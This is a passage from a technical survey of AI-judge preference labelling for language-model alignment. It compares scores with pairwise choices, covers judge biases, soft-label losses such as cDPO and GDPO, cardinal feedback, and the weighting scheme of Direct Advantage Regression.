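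He et al. examined whether tied scores are meaningful. No human scores exist for these datasets, so they compared each judge's scores with GPT-4's. Qwen2-72B's scores correlated with GPT-4's at 0.80 over all answers and 0.83 over answers from pairs that Qwen2-72B had tied. The two models therefore broadly agree about which tied pairs contain good answers and which contain bad ones, but this doesn't show that people would find the two answers in a pair equally good.

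### Using the whole distribution

Most ties disappear if one uses all of the judge's probabilities instead of its single most likely number. Suppose a judge's probabilities for two answers are as follows:

| Score | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 30% |
| 7 | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 30% | 10% |

The most likely score is 7 for both, but the weighted averages are 7.2 and 6.8. Lee et al. used the same kind of average in direct RLAIF. He et al. described their own scoring as a simplified version of that method, in which they took the number the judge wrote.

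Wang and colleagues found that the average judgement beat the most likely one in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompts and datasets. When the judge scored answers without first explaining its reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all of this gain came from ties. The average picked the right answer in 72% of the pairs that GPT-4o had tied, where a tie earns 50% credit. These ties made up 17% of all pairs, so breaking them added 3.7 points, close to GPT-4o's full gain of 4.0.

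A finer scale does not reliably reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one but still took the most likely number, GPT-4o's tie rate rose from 17% to 20%. Models tend to use only a few numbers, however many are available. Rounding the average to the nearest whole number worked much better on the longer scale, with ties on only 3% of pairs.

Averaging over the judge's possible scores adds little if the judge reasons first, because after reasoning it usually puts nearly all the probability on one score. The same happened with choices in the Constitutional AI experiments. Using the average, Llama-3.1-8B reached 72.7% on RewardBench with reasoning and 79.3% without it. Across all the judges and datasets, scoring worked better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt for each form of judgement, so reasoning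 might reduce accuracy less with a better prompt.

These results apply to both sides of the DAR comparison, in which He and colleagues used the least informative version of each label, a single written score and a single written choice. A better reading of the probabilities would have raised both labels' agreement with human labels. Finding out which would gain more requires testing the same judges with the better reading on both sides, as Wang and colleagues did.

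### Strong judges and weak judges

The next table gives their results for scores and choices when both use the judge's full probabilities. Choices combine the two orders before a winner is picked, and ties count as half right. Each figure is the better of two runs, one with reasoning and one without.

| Judge | RewardBench, score | RewardBench, choice | MT-Bench, score | MT-Bench, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
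| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 69.7% | 81.6% | 75.4% |

On both datasets, GPT-4o agreed better with human labels when choosing between responses than when scoring them. The three small judges agreed better when scoring, though Mistral-7B's half-point difference on MT-Bench is too small to count. These results support He and colleagues' finding for small judges, even with the two problems in combining orders and counting ties removed, but the GPT-4o result suggests the opposite for strong judges.

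Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers takes a more capable model, because the judge has to consider both at once and use each to assess the other. A model that can do this has a reference point that it lacks when judging a single answer. The small judges also relied heavily on reasoning when choosing between answers. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below chance.

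Wang and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which the judge sees both answers in one prompt and scores each. This can help a judge that struggles with choices. With the hybrid, Llama-3.1-8B reached 82.3% on MT-Bench, slightly higher than when it chose between the answers or scored each one alone. On RewardBench, however, it did worse with the hybrid than when it scored each answer alone.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also used choices rather than scores for online safety training in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They cited Lanchantin and colleagues for the view that language models compare answers more reliably than they score them.

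### Confident tone and other distractions

Features unrelated to quality can strongly influence a judge even if it usually agrees with people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features influence scores or choices more.

They began with pairs of MT-Bench answers and recorded which answer in each pair each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. They counted how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer. The four judges came from the Llama and Qwen families and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters.

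| Rewritten to be more | Switches by score | Switches by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Elaborate | 9.25% | 35.2% |
| Flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The team used the judges' probabilities for both scores and choices, and combined the two orders for choices, so the gap can't come from the crude reading that affected the DAR test. Larger judges were no more resistant. When choosing between responses, the 70-billion-parameter Llama switched in 37.8% of cases on average, and the 3-billion-parameter one in 32.8%.

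But switching isn't always a mistake, since some people might also prefer the more polite or confident version. Tripathi and colleagues compared each judge's preference with its own earlier one, not with human labels for the rewritten answers. A judge that gives every answer a 5 will never switch, so it can get a perfect result on this test while ignoring real differences.

A second experiment answers most of this objection. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as including certain keywords or writing exactly three paragraphs. In each pair, one answer followed every rule and the other broke one, two or three. The judges were told to assess only whether an answer followed the rules, and they usually identified the better answer, whether they scored or chose. When the team made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy by choice fell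 sharply, especially when that answer broke only one or two rules, while accuracy by score barely changed. The judges had a clear criterion and each pair had a right answer, so the loss of accuracy by choice was a real failure.

Scores and choices also differed on pairs in which both answers followed every rule, so the stated criterion gave no reason to prefer either. When scoring, judges gave the two answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When choosing between them, judges could declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases.

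Choices can also contradict each other across pairs. In another test by Tripathi and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 7.6%. Giving each answer a single score prevents these contradictions, because numbers always have a consistent order.

### Answers of nearly equal quality

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied how stable judgements are when two answers are close in quality, as they often are late in training. He collected 29 questions with two good answers each and asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose between the answers 50 times in random order. He also had each judge score every answer 50 times.

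On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the judge's own majority verdict. Both judges were completely consistent on about a third of the questions, but on 28% of questions, more than a fifth of the choices went against the majority. Because the order of the answers varied, position bias as well as random sampling could have caused some of these disagreements. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 72% of questions, so not all judges share the lean towards the second answer that He and colleagues found.

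Those figures come from a temperature of 1, at which the model samples its words at random. He and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which makes the model pick its most likely words, and inconsistent choices fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A stable judge can still be wrong, and its choices at a temperature of zero don't show which comparisons were close.

Yagubyan argues that forced choices exaggerate differences, because the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. But both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which leaves little room on the scale to separate them. A judge comparing them side by side may detect a real difference that its scores can't show. The study has no human labels, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

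The scores were also no more stable than the choices. The same judge's scores for the same answer typically varied by 0.6 points around their average. If that variation is roughly bell-shaped, scoring two answers once each would rank them correctly only about two times in three when their true scores differ by 0.36 points. Repeating the question helps with both scores and choices. For choices, the majority of 11 attempts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a single attempt.

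Prompt wording had a similar effect. Yagubyan rewrote the choice prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten questions with each of two judges, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. He and colleagues used one prompt for each task and form, so some of their smaller gaps between scores and choices may come from the wording.

### Choosing a form

The case for choices is strongest when the judge is capable and its probabilities are available to average over both orders of the responses. Choices also don't require a stable scale. Scores can be compared across prompts only if a 7 means the same thing for a poem, a recipe and medical advice, and even human raters' standards can drift, as Ziegler and colleagues found.

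Scores suit a judge that is small or has a strong position bias. They are also safer when the criterion is narrow and tone should not count, as with the formatting rules. When the policy writes several answers to each prompt, scoring takes fewer queries. Four answers need four scores, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 queries. For a single pair, both methods need two queries, but the scoring prompts are shorter.

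These recommendations are based on models released in 2023 and 2024. If choices overtake scores in agreement with human labels as judges become more capable, their advantage should be clearer with current models than it was with GPT-4o, but this extrapolates from one strong judge. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (*Fairness or Fluency?*, 2026) studied choices by newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B. They measured accuracy against the answer key of a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages, so their results can't update the figures for agreement with human labels.

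Newer judges can still be biased. When judges chose between an English answer and one in another language, most leaned towards the English answer if the question was also in English. A judge's familiarity with the text explained only part of this. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges also gave lower scores to answers in less common languages, so a team training a multilingual model can't expect to remove this bias just by switching between scores and choices.

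## What a binary label leaves out

Even an AI judge that always picked the same winner as people would lose information by reporting only "A is better". Suppose it would have graded four pairs of answers like this:

| Pair | Grade for A | Grade for B | Binary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer and a bad one | 9 | 2 | A |
| Two good answers | 9 | 8 | A |
| Two bad answers | 2 | 1 | A |
| Two equal answers | 7 | 7 | A or B |

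A binary label records only which of two answers the judge preferred, so a seven-point gap between their scores and a one-point gap produce the same label. A pair of good answers and a pair of bad ones can also get the same label, although a grade of 2 for the better answer suggests that the policy should write something quite different from either. If two answers are equally good, a judge that must choose still labels one as better. According to *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024), DPO treats every recorded label as certain.

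### What disagreement reveals

Human labels can restore some of this information because people disagree. If they prefer A with probability 0.60 on one pair and 0.95 on another, the Bradley-Terry formula gives reward differences of log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training fits these probabilities as closely as its reward functions allow, whatever process produced the labels.

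An AI judge at temperature zero always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. OAIF averages over both orders of the responses, which also yields one fixed winner per pair. Such a judge gives both pairs the label A, so the labels don't record the difference between 0.41 and 2.94.

The consequences for DPO follow from its loss. Let $p$ be the share of labels that favour A, and let $m$ be the margin, which is positive when training has raised A's probability relative to B's. The average loss on the pair and its slope are

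$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad L'(m) = \beta\,[\sigma(\beta m) - p]$$

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so $\sigma(\beta m) = p$ and $\beta m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With human labels, training should stop widening the margin when $\beta m$ reaches 0.41 on one pair and 2.94 on the other. If the judge always picks A, $p = 1$ and a wider margin always reduces the loss.

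Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the optimal policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty. In a small simulation with three answers and a consistent ranking, DPO converged on always giving the top answer at every penalty strength they tried. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) contains a related proof that widening the margin beyond the RLHF optimum still lowers the DPO loss unless a certain condition holds.

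Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so margins stay finite, but their size depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and how easily the network can tell the answers apart. On the 60% pair, the push should have fallen to zero when $\beta m$ reaches 0.41, but with a fixed verdict it still has 80% of its initial strength.

Human labels can have the same problem. Most preference datasets contain one label per pair, so the observed share preferring a response is 0% or 100%, even if a larger group would have split 80 to 20. Disagreement between labellers can still help when the network treats similar pairs alike. If labellers split 60 to 40 in favour of short answers over detailed ones, their conflicting labels on different pairs will limit how far the policy moves towards short answers. Labels from a judge that always preferred the short answer would not limit that movement.

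OAIF rarely trains the policy on the same pair twice, which prevents the policy from overfitting to a stored pair. But if a prompt had only two plausible answers, every new pair containing both would train the policy toward the same answer until it almost never generated the other.

A reward model can soften the effect of fixed verdicts. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues noted that fitting such verdicts exactly would require infinite rewards, which regularised reward models never reach, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. The rewards also preserve the order of the answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that one can still fit a reward function to perfectly consistent choices by scaling the rewards up, but the scale then no longer shows how much better one answer is.

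### Bounded targets and soft labels

IPO, one of the three losses that Guo and colleagues tried in OAIF, replaces the endless push with a fixed target. If a share $p$ of labels favours A, the average loss is

$$p\left(m-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(m+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

which is lowest at $\beta m = p - \frac{1}{2}$. The targets for the two human-labelled pairs are 0.10 and 0.45. With a judge that always picks A, both targets are 0.50. IPO therefore stops the margin from running away, and $\beta$ controls the policy again, but it can't recover the difference between the pairs.

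IPO also constrains only the answers in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example in which IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of two answers but leaves the probability of a third open, so the KL divergence can grow without limit. Online sampling should reduce this risk, because an answer that gains probability will start to appear in the pairs.

To recover the difference, the judge has to supply more than a verdict. It can give a soft label, which is a probability $\hat{p}$ that A is better. Lee and colleagues used soft labels to train their reward model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get one from an AI judge: average its verdicts over repeated queries (which requires some randomness in the judge), ask it for a numerical preference, or read its probabilities for the two labels. When a labeller supplies only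 choices, *RE-PO* (2025) proposes estimating from the data how far to trust each label.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) puts $\hat{p}$ in place of $p$ in the average DPO loss, which restores the targets of 0.41 and 2.94 if the judge's probabilities match people's. Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, proposed geometric DPO (GDPO) instead:

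$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(2\hat{p}-1)\,m\big)$$

The factor $2\hat{p}-1$ is zero for a tie and one for a certain preference. GDPO ignores tied pairs, whereas cDPO pulls their margins back to zero. For any other pair, GDPO still sets no finite target for the margin, but it pushes the margin up less when the judge is unsure.

| Loss | $\hat{p}$ = 0.60 | $\hat{p}$ = 0.95 | Judge always picks A |
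|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO, target for $\beta m$ | 0.41 | 2.94 | No limit |
| IPO with soft labels, target for $\beta m$ | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| GDPO, target for $\beta m$ | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| GDPO, initial push compared with DPO's | 20% | 90% | 100% |

### An experiment with the judge's probabilities

Furuta and colleagues tested these losses offline, with PaLM 2-XS as the policy and PaLM 2-L as the judge. For the soft labels, they averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers. They rounded those averages to get the binary labels, so the comparison holds the judge and the answers fixed.

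The standard datasets contained mostly easy pairs, with soft labels of 0.95 or more. To get pairs with a less clear preference, the team paired preferred answers from those datasets with new ones from PaLM 2-L. They also built a dataset of plans for everyday activities, such as seeing a film. The table gives each policy's win rate against answers from PaLM 2-L.

| Task | DPO, binary labels | cDPO, soft labels | GDPO, soft labels |
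|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.90% | 17.20% | 19.30% |
| Helpfulness | 86.21% | 83.28% | 88.90% |
| Harmlessness | 75.40% | 74.97% | 77.70% |
| Plans | 83.16% | 75.96% | 85.48% |
| Plans, without the most confident labels | 84.79% | 68.64% | 86.88% |

GDPO beat DPO by two to three points on every task. The gaps are small for test sets of 861 to 1,639 prompts, but they consistently favor GDPO, and the same change also improved IPO.

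The poor results of cDPO are more surprising, because it is the loss that restores the correct finite margins. Furuta and colleagues found that cDPO predicted the judge's labels best of the three, yet produced worse answers than plain DPO on most tasks. They tested the policy's most probable answer, and suggested that it depends on the starting model as well as the margin. If the starting model strongly favours a mediocre answer, a modest and accurate margin may leave that answer the most probable, while DPO's exaggerated margin displaces it. On this evidence, soft labels help mainly by making doubtful pairs count less.

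PaLM 2-L both labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results, and no people checked the results. On the planning task, GDPO worked best with a $\beta$ of 0.3 and DPO with 0.1, so a fair comparison depends on tuning $\beta$ for each loss. In a smaller online test on planning, GDPO again did best, both when a small reward model labelled the fresh answers and when the policy labelled its own. Neither set-up used a large prompted judge like the one in OAIF.

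A soft label measures the judge's confidence, which can differ from how much better the preferred answer is. A judge may assign a 99% probability that an answer without a spelling mistake is better than one with it, and the same probability that correct medical advice is better than dangerous advice. GDPO would give the two pairs equal weight.

### Why choosing a model requires the size of preferences

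Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that choices between answers can't always identify the best model. They call such choices ordinal feedback, because they give only an order. Cardinal feedback also gives the size of each difference. A small example contains most of the proof:

| Prompt | Model A's grade | Model B's grade | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 8 | 3 | A's |
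| Film recommendation | 7 | 8 | B's |
| Total | 15 | 11 | One each |

Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B gives the better film recommendation. One developer values the medical improvement at five points and the better recommendation at one, so model A is better for them by four points. A second developer prefers the same answers but reverses the values, so model B is better for them. Both developers' binary labels record one win for each model. An algorithm that uses only these labels has to return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the worse model for their needs. More labels of the same kind don't help, because the two developers would agree on all of them.

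The theorem assumes finite sets of prompts and answers and a single developer with preferences over whole models. These preferences must be complete and transitive, so that they rank every model without cycles. They must also be continuous, with no sudden jumps, and independent, which means that mixing the same third model into both options doesn't reverse a preference. Whitfill and Slocum show that the value of a model then has the form

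$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the value of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Adding a constant to every answer's value on one prompt doesn't change which model is best. Neither does multiplying all the values on all prompts by the same positive number. But doubling the differences on one prompt alone can change the best model without changing a single choice. With accurate values for the differences between all possible answers, maximising $U$ always finds the best available model.

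The result matters only if improving one answer makes another worse. A model that could give the best answer to every prompt would need no information about how much better one answer is than another. Such trade-offs seem to occur. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. A KL penalty also creates trade-offs because it limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, so that movement has to go where it helps most.

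The theorem also covers only choices between answers to the same prompt. A labeller who compared whole models, or said which of two improvements mattered more, would supply some of the missing information, and that feedback would still be ordinal. And the theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often choices lead to the wrong model in practice.

RLHF may not escape the theorem by inferring the size of an improvement from how much annotators disagree. Whitfill and Slocum argue that disagreement shows how obvious an improvement is, which may have little to do with how important it is. In their example, a response with a spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice would both lose nearly every comparison.

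### Asking people what an improvement is worth

To measure the size of preferences directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, assessed more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dataset. For part of the dataset, they valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum reported that giving amounts took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing.

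The team adapted DPO to these amounts by training the policy with the loss $(\beta m - w)^2$, where $w$ is the stated value of A's advantage. This method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), works like IPO with a separate target for each pair.

The first experiment compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which whole model they preferred. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33% (both could be right if the labeller was indifferent). Binary choices were therefore enough in most cases. The team piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so CDPO's advantage may be somewhat inflated.

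In the second experiment, a reward model instead of people labelled pairs from a large public dataset, giving DPO only the winner and CDPO the exact difference in reward. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with CDPO had a mean reward about 50% higher than one trained with DPO. CDPO also did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage came from pairs with medium and large differences. Because the same reward model set the labels and scored the answers, the result shows how useful the sizes of these differences can be when they are free of error.

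The third experiment used the human amounts with the same training procedure.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ordered correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled pairs as differing in substance or in style. CDPO did better than DPO on the substantive pairs and worse on the stylistic ones, which fits the theory. But both policies ordered the pairs barely better than chance, and the Arena-Hard gain, which Whitfill and Slocum describe as almost 55% more wins, is only 2.1 points. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by at most 0.4 points. The results also changed greatly with $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO ordered 65%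 of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both ordered only 34% correctly.

CDPO and DPO differ in both their loss and their labels. IPO uses a squared loss but gives every pair the same target, so a run with it would have helped to show how much of the gain came from labeling the size of each preference.

### When grades are inconsistent

The usual objection to proposals like this is that people don't use numbers consistently. Pukdee and colleagues say that people often find it far easier to make choices than to give calibrated scores. Ratings can also drift, as they did in Ziegler and colleagues' work. In Whitfill and Slocum's study, labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

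Some inconsistencies do no harm. If a rater is generous to every answer on one prompt, the generosity cancels out in the difference between two answers' ratings. If one rater states amounts twice as large as another's, dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did, corrects this. But the correction assumes that raters see similar material. If one rater gets all the medical questions and another all the film recommendations, it also removes a real difference in importance between the topics.

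Scales that vary between prompts are a bigger problem. In the example above, suppose a rater exaggerates differences between film recommendations by a factor of $k$ relative to medical answers. The one-point loss is then graded as a loss of $k$ points, and model A still has the better grades overall as long as $k$ is below 5. In general, grades still identify the better model when the real differences in importance are larger than the distortion.

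Random errors are easier to tolerate. If each recorded difference has an independent, normally distributed error, choosing a model by its grades gives the wrong answer about 8% of the time when the standard deviation is 2 points and about 24% of the time when it is 4. Perfectly accurate choices would still leave the models tied, and breaking the tie with a coin toss would give the wrong answer half the time.

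The advantage of grades disappears when all the improvements matter about equally. Counting wins is then enough to find the better model, and grades mostly add noise. The advantage also disappears if raters can't reliably tell which answer is better, because knowing how strongly they prefer an answer is of little use when they prefer the wrong one. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, notes that people often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what a model can learn from any reward signal.

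Whitfill and Slocum's amounts came from people, so their results support a richer form of label but don't in themselves favor AI judges. Using one AI judge for all the grades removes differences between raters, but the judge's scale can still vary between prompts. A scale from 1 to 10 also limits any difference to nine points. Because the judge grades how well each answer does its task, it could score a useless answer about films as far below a good one as it scores dangerous medical advice below sound advice. DAR trains on scores of this kind, so the theorem supports it only to the extent that the gaps between scores reflect how much each improvement matters. The reward-model experiment can't show whether they do, because it used the same scores for training and for defining importance.

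## Training on AI scores: Direct Advantage Regression

Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) trains the policy on an AI judge's scores, so in principle it can learn from how much better the judge rates one answer than another, which OAIF discards. He et al. reported that DAR beat online DPO on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. But with their published settings, an answer that scores slightly above average usually gets the same weight as an excellent one, so these results are weak evidence that fine-grained scores help.

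*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) revises the work, adding new baselines and newer models. It renames the method Dual-regularized Advantage Regression but keeps the algorithm.

### An objective with two penalties

DAR starts from the advantage of an answer, which is its score minus the average score of the current policy's answers to the same prompt:

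$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V_t(x)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score and $V_t(x)$ is the average. An answer with a score of 8 has an advantage of 2 if the policy averages 6 on that prompt, and −1 if it averages 9. Training then maximises the average advantage minus two KL penalties:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\big] - \beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_t\big]\Big)$$

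The penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the usual one in RLHF. The other penalty keeps the updated policy $\pi_\theta$ close to the current policy $\pi_t$, which wrote the answers. PPO limits its updates for the same reason, by clipping them. The constant $\beta$ sets the total strength of the penalties and $\alpha$ sets the reference model's share. (This is the notation of the 2026 paper. The 2025 paper gives each penalty its own coefficient, and the two coefficients add up to $\beta$.)

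Both divergences are averages of log-probabilities over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one expression. After dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign, the problem is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\Big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence between the policy and a distribution proportional to the expression in the inner brackets. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is

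$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\big(A(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This solution blends the reference model with the current policy, then shifts probability towards answers with a high advantage. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the solution that DPO starts from, while $\alpha=0$ gives the solution of advantage-weighted regression, a 2019 reinforcement learning method that He and colleagues built on.

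DPO avoids computing $Z(x)$ by comparing two answers. DAR instead trains the policy to imitate $\pi^*$ by minimising $\mathrm{KL}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$. For any one prompt, $Z(x)$ only rescales this loss, so DAR can leave it out. Since the answers come from $\pi_t$ and not from $\pi^*$, each needs a weight to correct for the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAR}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

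Without the first two factors, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own answers. The first factor, the regularisation weight, shrinks when an answer is much more probable under the policy than under the reference model. The second, the advantage weight, grows with the score. Neither weight is ever negative, so DAR doesn't directly lower the probability of any answer, and a bad answer becomes less likely because the probability of better ones rises.

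In the 2026 paper, He and colleagues argue that standard methods hold the policy near both the reference model and the current policy, which excludes good answers that the reference model would rarely give. DAR's blended target moves as the policy improves, so they expect it to reach more of those answers. The formula suggests a more limited effect in the long run. Once the policy stops changing, $\pi^*$ and $\pi_t$ are the same distribution $\pi$, and solving for it gives

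$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha\beta}\right)$$

This is the standard RLHF solution with a penalty of strength $\alpha\beta$. In theory, the penalty towards the current policy therefore affects how training proceeds and how fast, but not the policy it converges to. At the published settings, $\alpha\beta$ is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, compared with penalties of 0.03 for RLOO and 0.04 for GRPO. The scales differ somewhat because DAR standardises its advantages. A weaker penalty may not explain DAR's results, since the team also tried 0.005 for RLOO and 0.001 for GRPO when tuning them.

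### Four answers through one update

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt and the judge scores them 8, 6, 6 and 4. DAR turns these scores into weights as follows:

1. Subtract the average of the four scores, which is 6. The advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2.
2. Divide by the standard deviation of all the advantages in the batch. If these four were the whole batch, it would be 1.41, and the results would be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.
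3. Divide by $\beta = 0.05$ and take the exponential. This gives about 1.9 trillion for the best answer, 1 for each middle answer and practically 0 for the worst.
4. Multiply by the regularisation weight. At the start of training it is 1 for every answer, because the policy still equals the reference model.
5. Reduce any weight above 20 to 20. The final weights are 20, 1, 1 and 0.

These weights are calculated from the published formula and settings, not taken from an example by He and colleagues. The 2026 paper keeps the same steps, $\beta$ and cap for training on AI scores, so the calculation applies to both versions.

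The cap on advantage weights matters because it could affect many answers. A weight reaches its cap of 20 when the standardised advantage is $0.05 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.15$, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. If the standardised advantages followed a normal distribution, about 44% of answers would reach the cap.

The cap also limits how far an update moves the policy, which is the purpose of the KL penalties. If these four answers were the only possible ones and the policy gave each a 25% probability, the exact solution $\pi^*$ would give nearly all the probability to the best answer. The capped weights aim for 91% on that answer and 4.5% on each of the two middle ones. At these settings, the cap and the small learning rate are the main limits on the size of an update.

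### How much of the score survives

The judge gives whole-number scores, so an answer that beats the average of its group of four does so by at least a quarter of a point. That is enough to reach the cap if the batch's standard deviation is below about 1.67 points. The following weights assume a standard deviation of 1.41 and a policy that still equals the reference model.

| Scores | Weights |
|---|---|
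| 8, 6, 6, 4 | 20, 1, 1, 0 |
| 10, 6, 6, 2 | 20, 1, 1, 0 |
| 5, 3, 3, 1 | 20, 1, 1, 0 |
| 8, 7, 6, 3 | 20, 20, 1, 0 |
| 7, 6, 6, 6 | 20, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The weights depend mostly on whether an answer scores above, at or below the average for its prompt. A two-point lead produces the same weights as a four-point lead, and a set of good answers produces the same weights as a set of mediocre ones. An answer that scores 7 can count as much as one that scores 8.

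That is still more than a binary label records. When four answers tie, each gets a weight of 1, which leaves the policy unchanged on average because imitating its own random answers pushes it in no particular direction. OAIF would require choosing one answer as better despite the tie. A score also places an answer relative to three others instead of just one.

But at these settings, DAR mostly loses the information that Whitfill and Slocum considered essential. Because the standard deviation comes from the whole batch, a five-point improvement on a medical question starts with a larger advantage than a one-point improvement on a film recommendation. The cap then gives both better answers the same weight, 20.

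The cap also weakens the reference penalty, because it applies to the product of the two weights. Dong and colleagues mentioned a probability ratio of $e^{25}$ for RLHF. If the policy has made an answer $e^{25}$ times as probable as the reference model did, the regularisation weight is $e^{-2.5}$, or 0.08. This lowers the total weight of an average answer from 1 to 0.08. The answer that scored 8 keeps its weight of 20, because the product is still in the hundreds of billions before capping.

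Ablations on the helpfulness task are broadly consistent with this. He et al. found that $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.03 did nearly as well as 0.05, as expected if most good answers reach the cap at all three settings. A $\beta$ of 0.1 did worse. A cap of 20 worked better than higher or lower caps.

Raising $\alpha$, the reference model's share of the penalty, from 10% to 80% made answers shorter and lowered the win rate. In the 2026 paper, He and colleagues also removed the reference penalty altogether. The policy then wrote needlessly long answers, and 8% of them never reached an end marker. Even a small reference penalty therefore matters, perhaps because it still affects answers close to the average.

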